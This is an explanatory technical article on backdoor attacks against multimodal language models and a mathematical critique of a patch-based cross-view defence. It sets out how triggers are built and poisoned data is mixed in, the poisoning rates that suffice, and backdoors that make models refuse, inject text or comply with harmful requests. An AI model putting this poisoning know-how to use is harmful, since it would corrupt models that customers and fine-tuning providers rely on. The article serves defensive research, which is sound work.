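# Defending multimodal large language models against backdoor attacks: patch-based and cross-view regularisation approaches

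## How backdoors enter models that read images and text

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input, so it can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as well as one without a backdoor on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it gives the response the attacker chose, such as a refusal or a false description of the image.

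Backdoor attacks predate MLLMs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it bore a certain sticker, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. They were worried about the supply chain, because training is expensive and people therefore pay someone else to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. MLLMs cost even more to train, and people outsource and adapt them in the same way.

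### Architecture and fine-tuning

An MLLM has three main parts. The image encoder turns a picture into a set of feature vectors. The adapter, a small trainable module that some papers call a projector or connector, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model takes the visual tokens together with the user's instruction and writes a response token by token, a token being a word or part of one. If I is the image, q the instruction and y the response, the model gives the response the probability

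p(y | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) · p(y₂ | y₁, I, q) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, I, q) · …

Adapters differ in ways that matter when searching for a trigger. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, passes 576 visual tokens to its language model, each corresponding to one small square of the image (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*). BLIP-2 compresses the image into 32 tokens that do not correspond to individual squares. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) mapped which parts of one photograph these 32 tokens drew on. One token covered a broad area that included the trigger, while three others each focused on a different plate of food. OpenFlamingo instead feeds image features into the language model through extra attention layers.

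Developers adapt these models by supervised fine-tuning. Each training example consists of an image I, an instruction q and the response y that a good model should give. Training adjusts some or all of the weights to minimise the average of −log p(y | I, q), which makes the listed responses more probable. The loss doesn't measure whether a response is true. If a few hundred examples pair a small coloured square with the word "banana", the easiest way for the model to lower the loss on them is to learn to associate the square with "banana".

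Companies now sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset and the provider runs the training, so the customer never touches the weights. Rong and colleagues study attacks in this setting because the provider has little or no control over the contents of the dataset, which may be crowdsourced. A patch pasted onto images suits an attacker here because making one requires no access to the model.

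### The attack, stated formally

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, give a compact definition. Let f be the model, x a clean input with correct output y, B the function that adds the trigger, and c the function that picks the target output. A backdoored model satisfies

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y).

This formulation was written for image classifiers. For an MLLM, x is an image paired with an instruction, and y is text. The target c(y) may be constant, as when every triggered image produces the same refusal, or it may depend on y, as when the attacker inserts one word into an otherwise correct caption.

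To get such a model, the attacker takes some clean triples, applies B to the images, swaps in the target responses and mixes the results into the training set. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples treated this way. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on MLLMs, adds 1,000 poisoned triples to 20,000 clean ones, for a poisoning rate of about 5%. With 200 poisoned triples, the rate is about 1%.

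Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test data contain no triggers. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the buyer only checks that a model's accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold, and the backdoor does not lower that accuracy. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of US traffic signs on Swedish ones, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger appeared.

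Attackers differ in how much of the training process they control. The weakest can only contribute data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) studies an adversary who adds a few samples to the training set and has no access to the learning system. The strongest attacker runs the training, chooses the loss and hands over a finished model. An attack that requires this control is no threat to a company that does its own fine-tuning.

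### Families of triggers

In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test their defence on six triggers that together cover most of the designs in the literature. All six first appeared in work on classifiers or older question-answering networks.

The BadNets trigger is a local patch. Adding it to an image I gives (1 − m)·I + m·p, where p is the pattern and the mask m equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The patch can be tiny, as in TrojVLM, where a 20 × 20 pixel square covers less than 0.8% of the image.

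To add a blended trigger, the attacker mixes a second image t faintly into the original image I, giving (1 − λ)·I + λ·t. *BackdoorVLM* uses a Hello Kitty picture as t, with λ = 0.2. A defender cannot remove the trigger by cutting out one region, because it covers the whole image.

Some triggers are hidden in an image's low frequencies, which are its gradual changes of tone, rather than in its high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as edges. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) found that many existing triggers leave severe high-frequency artefacts that natural photographs do not show, and then constructed triggers without them. Smoothing an image, an obvious countermeasure, mainly removes high frequencies, so it does little to remove these triggers.

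WaNet warps the image instead of adding content to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid over the picture (4 × 4 in the main experiments), shifts each grid point by a small random amount, interpolates smoothly between the points and uses the same warp every time. In a test with human inspectors, Nguyen and Tran report a fooling rate of 28.0% for WaNet, against 7.7% or less for four older triggers. However, their first models learned to detect pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and an existing defence detected the backdoor. They fixed this by adding training images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor.

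Input-dependent triggers change from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network to produce a pattern for each image, and they train the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier assigned 99.32% of images carrying their own pattern to the target class and correctly labelled 88.16% of images carrying another image's pattern. The attacker has to control the whole training run. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (ISSBA), by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), the attacker only has to alter data. An encoder hides a short string in each image as invisible noise that differs from image to image.

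DualKey splits the trigger into two keys, one in the image and one in the text. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021), the image has a patch at its centre and the question begins with "consider"; neither key alone should activate the backdoor. Networks tend to learn only the word because it is easier, so the attackers divided the poisoned data into three equal parts. One part had both keys and the target answer, while the other two each had a single key and the correct answer. The attack reached a success rate of over 98% with 1% of the data poisoned.

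It is doubtful that DualKey works as intended on a modern MLLM, activating only when both the trigger word and the image patch are present. *BackdoorVLM* trained it on LLaVA-1.5, without the single-key examples, to make the model describe the Mona Lisa whatever the picture showed. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with both keys, 97.0% with the word alone and 8.8% with the patch alone, so it was effectively a text backdoor. Adding single-key examples restored the intended behaviour on Qwen2.5-VL (95.7% with both keys, 3.1% with the word alone), but on LLaVA-1.5 the figures were 55.5% and 43.4%. This matters for a defence that alters only the image, because it leaves the trigger word intact.

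Two further attacks are designed for MLLMs, and both aim to leave the rest of the response intact. In TrojVLM, the attacker inserts the target text at a random position in a correct caption and trains only the adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning on these interrupted captions produces nonsense like "eating a spoon", so Lyu and colleagues add a second loss that keeps each predicted token's vector close to that of the correct token. On the Flickr8k caption dataset, the target text appeared for 97.9% of images containing the trigger, and the rest of the caption scored as well as captions from a model without the backdoor.

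VLOOD, the attack presented in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), does not assume that the attacker has the original training data. It starts from a trained model and uses 3,000 clean image–text pairs from a different dataset plus 3,000 poisoned copies. Because half of these examples are poisoned, the attacker must control the training. With the standard loss alone, the target text appeared in 62.7% of responses to clean images. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on clean images stopped this, but it also cut the attack's success on triggered images from 99.9% to zero. Restoring the backdoor required another loss and a scheme for reweighting clean and poisoned examples. For defenders, the intermediate result suggests that training a backdoored model to imitate a clean one, where one is available,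 can remove the backdoor.

### How readily backdoors form

*BackdoorVLM* compares the effects of fine-tuning different parts of a model on the same poisoned data. It tests five target behaviours. In targeted refusal, the model gives a fixed refusal. In malicious injection, it answers correctly and then appends a fixed phrase. In a jailbreak, it complies with harmful requests. In concept substitution, it says "banana" instead of "car". Perceptual hijack is the Mona Lisa attack. The table below shows the percentage of triggered inputs that produced the target output, with a patch as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

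| Part tuned | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model only | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and adapter | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| Whole model | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Language model and adapter, LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
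| Whole model, LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

Freezing part of the model evidently does not protect it. A refusal backdoor forms almost perfectly whichever part is trained, and TrojVLM shows that training the adapter alone is enough for a backdoor that inserts text. Behaviours tied to the content of the picture are harder to plant, and the Mona Lisa attack works better when the encoder is trained than when the language model is. In the last row, the figure for substitution is low, and the model also wrote "banana" for 12.8% of inputs without a trigger.

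Small differences in the table deserve little weight. A separate experiment in the same benchmark also used a patch at about 5% and tuned the language model and adapter, but it gave 65.4% for the hijack, compared with 59.5% in the table.

The poisoning rate matters far more than which part of the model is tuned. On LLaVA-1.5, with 1% of the data poisoned (200 examples), the patch trigger produced no refusals, while the blended trigger produced them 97.3% of the time and a single trigger word in the instruction 100% of the time. At 5%, the patch reached 99.0%. The rate a patch needs also depends on training length. The main runs lasted two epochs (passes through the data), and with longer training the patch began to work at 1% for some of the text-like targets. A defence tested against patches at 5% is therefore tested against a backdoor that the model has learned well.

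### Measuring attack and damage

Suppose the target output is the word "banana", and a person has captioned a photograph "a brown dog runs along the beach". Given the clean photograph, the model writes "a brown dog runs on the beach". When the trigger is added, it writes "a brown dog banana runs on the beach".

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. If the target is any caption containing "banana", and 990 of 1,000 triggered photographs produce such a caption, the ASR is 99%.

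BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure the overlap between a generated caption and human ones. BLEU-4 calculates the fraction of the caption's runs of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the human caption. For the clean output, these fractions are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4. Their geometric mean is 0.49, which papers report as 49. The penalty for captions that are too short does not apply here. CIDEr also compares short runs of words, but gives more weight to runs that are rare across the dataset, so "brown dog" counts for more than "on the". CIDEr scores can exceed 100. Clean performance is the model's score on inputs without a trigger, measured with these metrics for captions or as accuracy for questions.

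Each of these measures has limitations. Fang and colleagues count any output containing "banana" as a success. This rule is easy to automate but, as they acknowledge, it misses malicious answers that use other words. It would also count a truthful caption that mentions a banana. *BackdoorVLM* is stricter and counts only the exact refusal sentence. Walmer and colleagues exclude questions for which the target is a correct answer. The TrojVLM and VLOOD studies delete the target text from captions of triggered images before scoring them, so a high CIDEr score means only that the rest of the caption is good.

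The fair baseline for a backdoored model's performance on clean images is a model that received the same fine-tuning without the poison. In *BackdoorVLM*, the CIDEr score of Qwen2.5-VL on clean images rises from 37.6 before fine-tuning to about 138 after fine-tuning on poisoned data. The score rises because the model learned the terse style of the human captions, and matching that style raises the CIDEr score, not because the poison improves captions.

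### Where a defender can act

Defences fall into four groups according to when the defender steps in, and each demands something that not every defender has.

| Point of action | Access the defender needs | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The training set, and usually a model trained on it | Some methods need it, some do not |
| Changing the training | Control of the loss and of the inputs during fine-tuning | Not necessarily |
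| Repairing the weights | The weights of the finished model | Usually a small trusted set |
| Checking inputs in use | Each incoming image; some methods also read the model's internals | Often a few reference images |

Filtering searches the training data for examples that stand out. Two older filters left VLOOD's ASR at 99.9%, and one of them, Beatrix, caught 3.57% of the poisoned samples. Lyu and colleagues explain that Beatrix checks one class label at a time, but a model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes. The test is somewhat artificial because the attacker in their scenario keeps the training data, so a victim could not filter it. Rong and colleagues designed their filter for MLLMs and for fine-tuning services, where the provider does hold the data. It relies on the model's attention concentrating on the trigger and needs no clean examples, but it requires fine-tuning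 twice.

Defenders who change the training process do not need to find the poisoned examples. Fang and colleagues add penalties to the loss for every example, based on the premise that backdoored outputs barely change when the image changes.

Methods that act on a finished model were mostly developed for classifiers, and their assumptions reflect that. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, since these may carry the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign every image to that class, and flags the model if one pattern is suspiciously small. STRIP, an input check, overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Li and colleagues argue that all three assume the trigger is the same in every image. The input-aware attack defeats each of them in its authors'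 tests on small classifiers. This is good evidence that the assumption matters, but weaker evidence about MLLMs with billions of weights.

A company that sells fine-tuning sees the data, runs the training, holds the weights and often serves the model afterwards, so it can defend against backdoors at all four stages. Someone who downloads a finished MLLM can repair it or screen its inputs. A customer who can only query the model through an interface is limited to input checks that work from the model's answers alone.

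## Training on two views of each image: the patch-based cross-view defence

Fang and colleagues' defence works during fine-tuning and needs no trusted clean data. Each training image goes through the model twice, once unchanged and once with a small region altered, and the defender adds three penalties to the usual loss. Two of them compare the model's behaviour on the two versions, and the third limits how certain the model's predictions can become. The second pass roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but running the finished model takes no extra computation.

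Given two slightly different copies of a beach photograph, a clean model might caption one "a dog runs on the beach" and the other "a brown dog running along the shore", both correctly. If the photograph carries a trigger, a backdoored model gives the target output both times. Fang and colleagues regard this invariance as an abnormality caused by the backdoor and absent from clean examples, so their method penalises it.

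Other defences use a similar premise to test inputs to a trained model. *STRIP* (2019) overlays other pictures on the incoming image, which should change a clean classifier's prediction. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, instead vary the text prompt and check how much the answers and their confidence change. The premise is harder to justify in Fang and colleagues' method because they disturb at most 5% of the image, which should leave its meaning intact, and because they use the comparison as a training loss.

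### Making the second view

For a training example with image I, instruction q and response y, the procedure is:

1. Pick a patch size at random, between 1% and 5% of the image's area, and a random position.
2. Mask the patch, replace it with random noise, or shuffle it. The result is the perturbed view I′.
3. Keep q and y exactly as they are.
4. Run the model on (I, q, y) and on (I′, q, y).

In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a square patch of this size is between 22 and 50 pixels wide. It can completely hide a 20 × 20 trigger, but a randomly placed patch seldom lands on one. If the trigger covers the whole image, as a blended picture or a warp does, at least 95% of it remains wherever the patch falls. The patch also leaves DualKey's trigger word intact.

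In both runs, the model receives the response from the training example instead of generating its own. At position t, its input is the image, the instruction and the earlier response tokens, y₁ to yₜ₋₁, and it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Call this distribution p for the original view and p′ for the perturbed one. The earlier tokens are the same in both runs, so any difference between p and p′ comes from the image. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) gives the same reason for using this setup in a loss for models that take video as input.

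### The three penalties and the total loss

The first penalty concerns features, the vectors that the model computes on its way to an answer. If h and h′ are the features of the two views at a middle layer, the feature-consistency loss for one example is their squared distance:

L_patch = ‖h − h′‖²

Minimising it pulls the features together. The aim is to stop the model from relying on any small local pattern.

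The cross-view discrepancy loss compares the next-token distributions, using cosine similarity:

L_cv = (1/|Ω|) · Σ cos(p, p′), where cos(p, p′) = Σᵥ p(v)·p′(v) / (‖p‖·‖p′‖)

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and Ω is the set of response positions in the batch, which excludes instruction tokens. Because probabilities cannot be negative, the cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the two distributions are the same and 0 when no token has a positive probability in both. Training minimises L_cv, which pushes the two predictions apart.

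The last penalty sets a floor under the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵥ p(v)·log p(v)

L_ent = (1/|Ω|) · Σ max(0, H₀ − H)

Positions with an entropy of at least H₀ add nothing to L_ent. Fang and colleagues include this term because pushing the predictions apart may make some of them extreme and overconfident.

The total adds the three penalties to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, L_task:

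L = L_task + λ₁·L_patch + λ₂·L_cv + λ₃·L_ent

The paper does not give the entropy threshold H₀ or the weights λ used for the main results, although it plots how the results change as each weight varies. Without these settings, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Nor can anyone calculate which penalty dominates, because the penalties have different scales. L_cv lies between 0 and 1, and L_ent between 0 and H₀, but a squared distance between feature vectors has no upper limit and depends on the number of features.

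### A worked example

Suppose the model can choose from only three tokens. In a poisoned example, the first token is the attacker's word "banana", and the trigger is visible in both views. In a clean example, the sentence so far is "a brown dog", and the tokens are "runs", "walks" and "sits".

| | Poisoned position | Clean position |
|---|---|---|
| Original view, p | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
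| Perturbed view, p′ | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) |
| Σᵥ p(v)·p′(v) | 0.9509 | 0.3550 |
| ‖p‖ and ‖p′‖ | 0.9801 and 0.9703 | 0.6164 and 0.5874 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9999 | 0.980 |

A probability of 0.98 for the attacker's word is realistic. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored text-only language models produce the attacker's target with confidence that is very high and even across tokens. Their detector flags an output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99, and in most of their tests it caught nearly every backdoored output.

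The discrepancy loss is higher at the poisoned position, as Fang and colleagues intend, but only by about 2%. However, training updates the model using the gradient of the loss, not its value.

### The gradient of the discrepancy loss

Fang and colleagues argue that this gradient is limited for clean outputs because they differ between views. Backdoored outputs, they say, are nearly identical between views, and this high similarity produces "an abnormally amplified gradient signal". They use this claim to explain how the defence can work when a batch contains one poisoned example or none.

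The claim can be checked with a short derivation. Write p̂ for p/‖p‖, the vector of length 1 that points the same way as p, and write s for the cosine similarity, so that s = p̂ · p̂′. Stretching p without turning it leaves p̂ unchanged, so only the part of a change that is perpendicular to p matters. The derivative of p̂ with respect to p is therefore

(1/‖p‖) · (Id − p̂p̂ᵀ)

where Id is the identity matrix. Multiplying by p̂′ gives the gradient of the similarity:

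∇s = (p̂′ − s·p̂) / ‖p‖

*Right Makes Might* (2026) derives the same formula in these two steps for the hidden states of a language model. To find the size of the gradient, note that p̂ and p̂′ both have length 1, so ‖p̂′ − s·p̂‖² = 1 − 2s² + s² = 1 − s². If φ is the angle between p and p′, then s = cos φ and

‖∇s‖ = sin φ / ‖p‖

*The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024) states this result for image representations, and it holds for any two vectors. As the two distributions converge, φ and the gradient both go to zero.

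In the worked example, the angle is 0.6° at the poisoned position and 11.3° at the clean one, and the gradients are 0.011 and 0.32 respectively. The clean position therefore gets a push about 30 times stronger, which is the reverse of what Fang and colleagues claim.

The gap widens one step further back. A model does not adjust probabilities directly. It computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. By the chain rule, the derivative of s with respect to the logit of token k is p(k) · (gₖ − Σⱼ p(j)·gⱼ), where g is the gradient ∇s. The sum is zero because g is perpendicular to p, which leaves

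∂s/∂zₖ = p(k) · gₖ

At the poisoned position, almost all of g is on the second token, whose probability is 0.01, so this step shrinks it a hundredfold. The gradient with respect to the logits is about 760 times smaller at the poisoned position (0.00015) than at the clean one (0.115).

This problem is known as saturation. As RStudio's *Winner takes all* (2018) explains, softmax saturates when the differences between logits are very large, and the logarithm in the usual cross-entropy loss undoes the exponential that causes it. Cosine similarity has no logarithm. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, does have one. If the defence used it to push the views apart instead, the clean position would still get the stronger push in this example, but only by a factor of about 13.

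The argument for amplification is therefore mistaken, because a high loss does not necessarily have a large gradient. It also conflicts with the method's premise. The more closely a backdoored output matches across views, the smaller the angle and the weaker the gradient, which falls to zero when the output is identical across views.

Training changes the weights, and these might affect the logits more strongly on poisoned examples than on clean ones. But the effect would have to be hundreds of times stronger on poisoned examples for the claim to hold, and Fang and colleagues argue for this amplification without measuring it. Averaging over Ω makes the claim even harder to defend. If 5% of the captions are poisoned and one word in ten is the target, target words make up 0.5% of the positions, so this loss acts almost entirely on clean text.

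### Which way the push goes

The discrepancy loss falls whenever the two predictions move apart, regardless of which is correct. At the poisoned position, "banana" is slightly more probable in the original view than in the perturbed one, so gradient descent widens the gap by raising its probability in the original view and lowering it in the perturbed view.

Suppose the patch covers the trigger. The original view still gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), but the perturbed view might give (0.02, 0.60, 0.38), because the trigger is hidden and the model goes back to describing the dog. The similarity is only 0.04, close to the minimum. The discrepancy loss therefore barely penalises a model with a working backdoor, which writes "banana" when the trigger is visible and a truthful caption when it is hidden. The loss's small remaining effect is again to make "banana" more likely in the original view.

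Much then depends on whether gradients flow through both views, which Fang and colleagues do not specify. *Perception Without Engagement* treats the perturbed prediction as a fixed reference and sends gradients only through the original one. If Fang and colleagues did the same, the discrepancy loss could act only through the prediction for the original view, and in both of these poisoned cases it would strengthen the backdoor. If gradients flow through both views, the loss also trains the model to avoid "banana" when part of the image is perturbed. That may carry over to unperturbed images with a trigger, but the formula does not guarantee it.

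The attack success rate falls by a large margin in Fang and colleagues' experiments, so some part of the training works against the backdoor, but their explanation for this effect fails.

### Predictable words in clean captions

Another part of the premise is that clean outputs vary between views. This is plausible for whole captions that a model writes freely, since one different word early on can change everything after it. It is much less plausible for the quantities in the loss, which are computed with the preceding words fixed. Many words, such as the "of" after "a man stands in front", follow from the preceding words almost regardless of the picture.

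Several studies have measured how much each token depends on the image when the preceding words stay fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, computed the probability of each token in answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with and without the image. For most tokens, the probability hardly changed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern on mathematical problems that depend heavily on a diagram. They compared predictions for the original image with predictions for an uninformative version of it, and the tokens whose predictions changed most were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) removed the image from geometry problems and found that 3.2% of about a million reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence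 on the image.

These figures do not transfer directly to captions, because many steps in a long geometric argument need no diagram, while a ten-word caption may name three or four visible things. However, these studies removed the image or its information, whereas Fang and colleagues disturb at most 5% of the image. If a model still produces a word without the image, it will certainly produce it when only a small square is missing.

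For a word like "of", the two views might well give (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the same numbers as at the poisoned position. The discrepancy loss depends only on these numbers, so it penalises "of" exactly as it penalises "banana". Low variation across views shows only that a token is predictable, which can be true of ordinary words as well as the attacker's.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues met the same difficulty in text-only models, where clean text also contains tokens of very high confidence. Their detector counts how many such tokens occur in a row and resets to zero at the first uncertain one. Runs are longer in a memorised target sentence because it has none of the points, frequent in clean text, where several continuations are possible. Fang and colleagues' loss does not use this difference, because it scores each position separately and averages the results. Their experiments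 also used a one-word target, which would leave no long run to find.

The loss has its strongest effect on clean words about which the model is moderately unsure, such as "runs", "walks" and "sits". For these words, the loss falls if the model changes its prediction of what the dog is doing because a few per cent of the picture, perhaps a corner of the sky, has changed. This trains the model to let irrelevant details alter its descriptions, which is one reason to expect worse performance on clean data.

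Fang and colleagues push apart a model's predictions for two images that are supposed to mean the same thing. Pushing predictions apart makes more sense when the perturbation destroys the image's meaning. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reward a model for predicting differently when random patches of the image are masked, so that it learns to rely on the image. They got the best results by masking 60% to 80% of the image. With that much missing, a model that uses the image ought to change its predictions.

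### Features together, outputs apart

L_patch and L_cv conflict, because perfect feature consistency between the two views gives the worst possible score on prediction discrepancy. The layers after the middle one compute the prediction from the middle layer's features, so if those features were the same at every position in both views, the two predictions would also be the same and their cosine similarity would be 1.

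A model can compromise by keeping the features close and making its later layers more sensitive to the small differences that remain. Suppose a change of size d in the features can alter the prediction by at most K·d. If L_patch makes d small while L_cv requires the predictions to differ, K has to be large. Small disturbances in the features can then have large effects on the output, which makes the model less robust. This conflict is weaker if h covers only some positions or averages over them, because the rest of the layer can then carry the difference.

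The model could also lower L_cv by detecting the patch itself. A masked square or a block of noise is easy to detect, and the later layers could learn to alter the prediction whenever one is present, without weakening the link between the trigger and the target. Images contain no such squares when the model is in use, so a triggered image would still produce "banana". Whether this happened in the experiments is unknown. A test on triggered images that also carry a disturbed patch away from the trigger would help to settle it. If the attack failed on those images but succeeded on ordinary triggered ones, the model would have learned to respond to the square.

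Feature consistency has a clearer reason to work than discrepancy does, at least when the patch covers a local trigger. Only one view then contains the trigger, and pulling the two views' features together makes it harder for later layers to detect. The discrepancy loss works against this, because it is lowest when the model reacts most sharply to the trigger. The balance between the two losses depends on λ₁ and λ₂.

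### The poisoned label stays in the data

None of the three penalties removes poisoned examples or corrects their responses, so the task loss still trains the model to write "banana" for triggered images. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p minus the one-hot vector for the word in the training example. At the poisoned position, this is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), with size 0.024. Although the model has almost learned the word by this point, this gradient is still about 160 times as large as that of the discrepancy loss with λ₂ = 1. Earlier in training, when "banana" has a probability of 0.1, the gradient on its logit has size 0.9.

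Timing makes this worse for the defender. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that, in image classifiers under nine attacks, training loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. It also fell faster at higher poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases, but in some BadNets cases the loss was no lower on poisoned examples than on clean ones. All of this evidence comes from classifiers. If MLLMs learn backdoors in a similar order, the probability of "banana" approaches 1 early, and the discrepancy loss has almost no effect on it for the rest of training. Before that point, the model has not yet learned the invariance that the loss is meant to attack.

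### What the entropy floor can correct

The entropy floor goes back to Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. They were concerned with overfitting, not with backdoors. A network that puts all its probability on one answer has often memorised its training data, so they penalised low entropy, and one of their variants applies the penalty only below a threshold. (Their printed formula for that variant has a minus sign that would reward low entropy. Fang and colleagues' version has the sign that matches the purpose.) They also give the gradient:

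∂H/∂zₖ = p(k) · (−log p(k) − H)

In the worked example, with natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.11 at the poisoned position and 1.03 at the clean one. If H₀ is set to 0.5 for illustration, the clean position is above the floor and incurs no penalty, while the poisoned one is well below it. At the poisoned position, the penalty pushes the logit of "banana" down with a force of 0.090·λ₃, and the task loss pushes it up with a force of 0.020. If λ₃ is 0.2, within the range Fang and colleagues plot, the downward force is 0.018, which nearly cancels the upward one. With these numbers, the entropy floor, which Fang and colleagues describe as a stabiliser, resists the backdoor far more than the discrepancy loss, which they call the core constraint.

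But the floor only limits how confident the model can be, not which word it ranks first. The distribution (0.86, 0.07, 0.07) has an entropy of 0.50, which meets the floor. "Banana" is still by far the most probable token, so a model that always writes its most probable token will write it. The floor can lower the attack success rate only indirectly, by shrinking the lead of the attacker's word so that something else may overturn it.

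The penalty also does not distinguish deserved confidence from undeserved confidence. The model is right to be nearly certain of "of" after "in front", but its entropy there is still below the floor, so the penalty moves probability to words that do not fit. A low H₀ exempts more of these correct predictions, but it also exempts "banana".

The entropy floor also does not prevent the model from making two predictions dissimilar by flattening one of them. The cosine similarity between a fully confident prediction and one spread evenly over V tokens is 1/√V, or about 0.006 for a vocabulary of 32,000. A flat prediction is useless, but it has the highest possible entropy, so it satisfies the floor. Fang and colleagues also define the floor only for the original view. The task loss ties the original prediction to the listed words, so the perturbed prediction is more likely to go flat.

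Wang, Guo and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave too much weight to pushing the views apart. The model began to produce unrelated words, and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the term. Entropy rose in both views as the model collapsed, so they penalised high entropy, the opposite of Fang and colleagues' floor. The danger is probably smaller in Fang and colleagues' method, because Wang, Guo and colleagues train by reinforcement learning and use a KL divergence that can grow without limit, whereas Fang and colleagues use a cosine similarity that cannot fall below zero. Still, the safe range for the weight was narrow. A value of 0.02 gave the best result for a model with 3 billion parameters but made one with 7 billion collapse without the entropy penalty.

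Earlier work gives no default for the missing entropy settings. In Pereyra and colleagues' experiments, the best weight for the confidence penalty was 0.1 for classifying small photographs, 2.0 for modelling English text and 2.5 for translation. The threshold matters just as much, because with H₀ = 0.1 the floor would not affect the poisoned position in the worked example, whose entropy is already 0.11.

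## What the patch-based cross-view defence achieved

Fang and colleagues tested their defence on three MLLMs from 2023: OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. They poisoned 5% of the examples in LADD, a set of images with instructions and descriptions, and fine-tuned the models on it. The models then captioned photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k. An attack counted as successful if the caption of a triggered image contained "banana". With the defence, the ASR fell from nearly 100% to between 27% and 61%, depending on the attack, the model and the dataset.

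The set-up closely resembles that of an earlier study of attacks, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which used the same three models, training data and target word. Its ten attacks included all six that Fang and colleagues chose. According to its 2025 supplement, the versions of OpenFlamingo and Otter it used share an image encoder and a small language model. Fang and colleagues do not specify which versions they used, but if they used these, their test on Otter is close to a repeat of their test on OpenFlamingo.

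### Attack success on OpenFlamingo

These are the results for OpenFlamingo on COCO. The first row is for images without a trigger.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | CIDEr, no defence | CIDEr, defended | BLEU-4, no defence | BLEU-4, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| BadNets | 98.9 | 48.7 | 1.5 | 45.5 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| Blended | 98.5 | 58.6 | 1.9 | 41.3 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
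| LowFrequency | 98.9 | 38.7 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| WaNet | 96.7 | 45.8 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| InputAware | 98.1 | 27.1 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| DualKey | 98.9 | 30.7 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 22.4 | 23.6 |

The defence weakens every attack substantially but leaves the backdoor usable, because between a quarter and three fifths of triggered images still produce the attacker's word. An attacker can also try more than once. If each BadNets image has an independent 48.7% chance of working, at least one of three will work about 86% of the time. The same calculation gives 61% for InputAware, the attack that the defence suppresses most.

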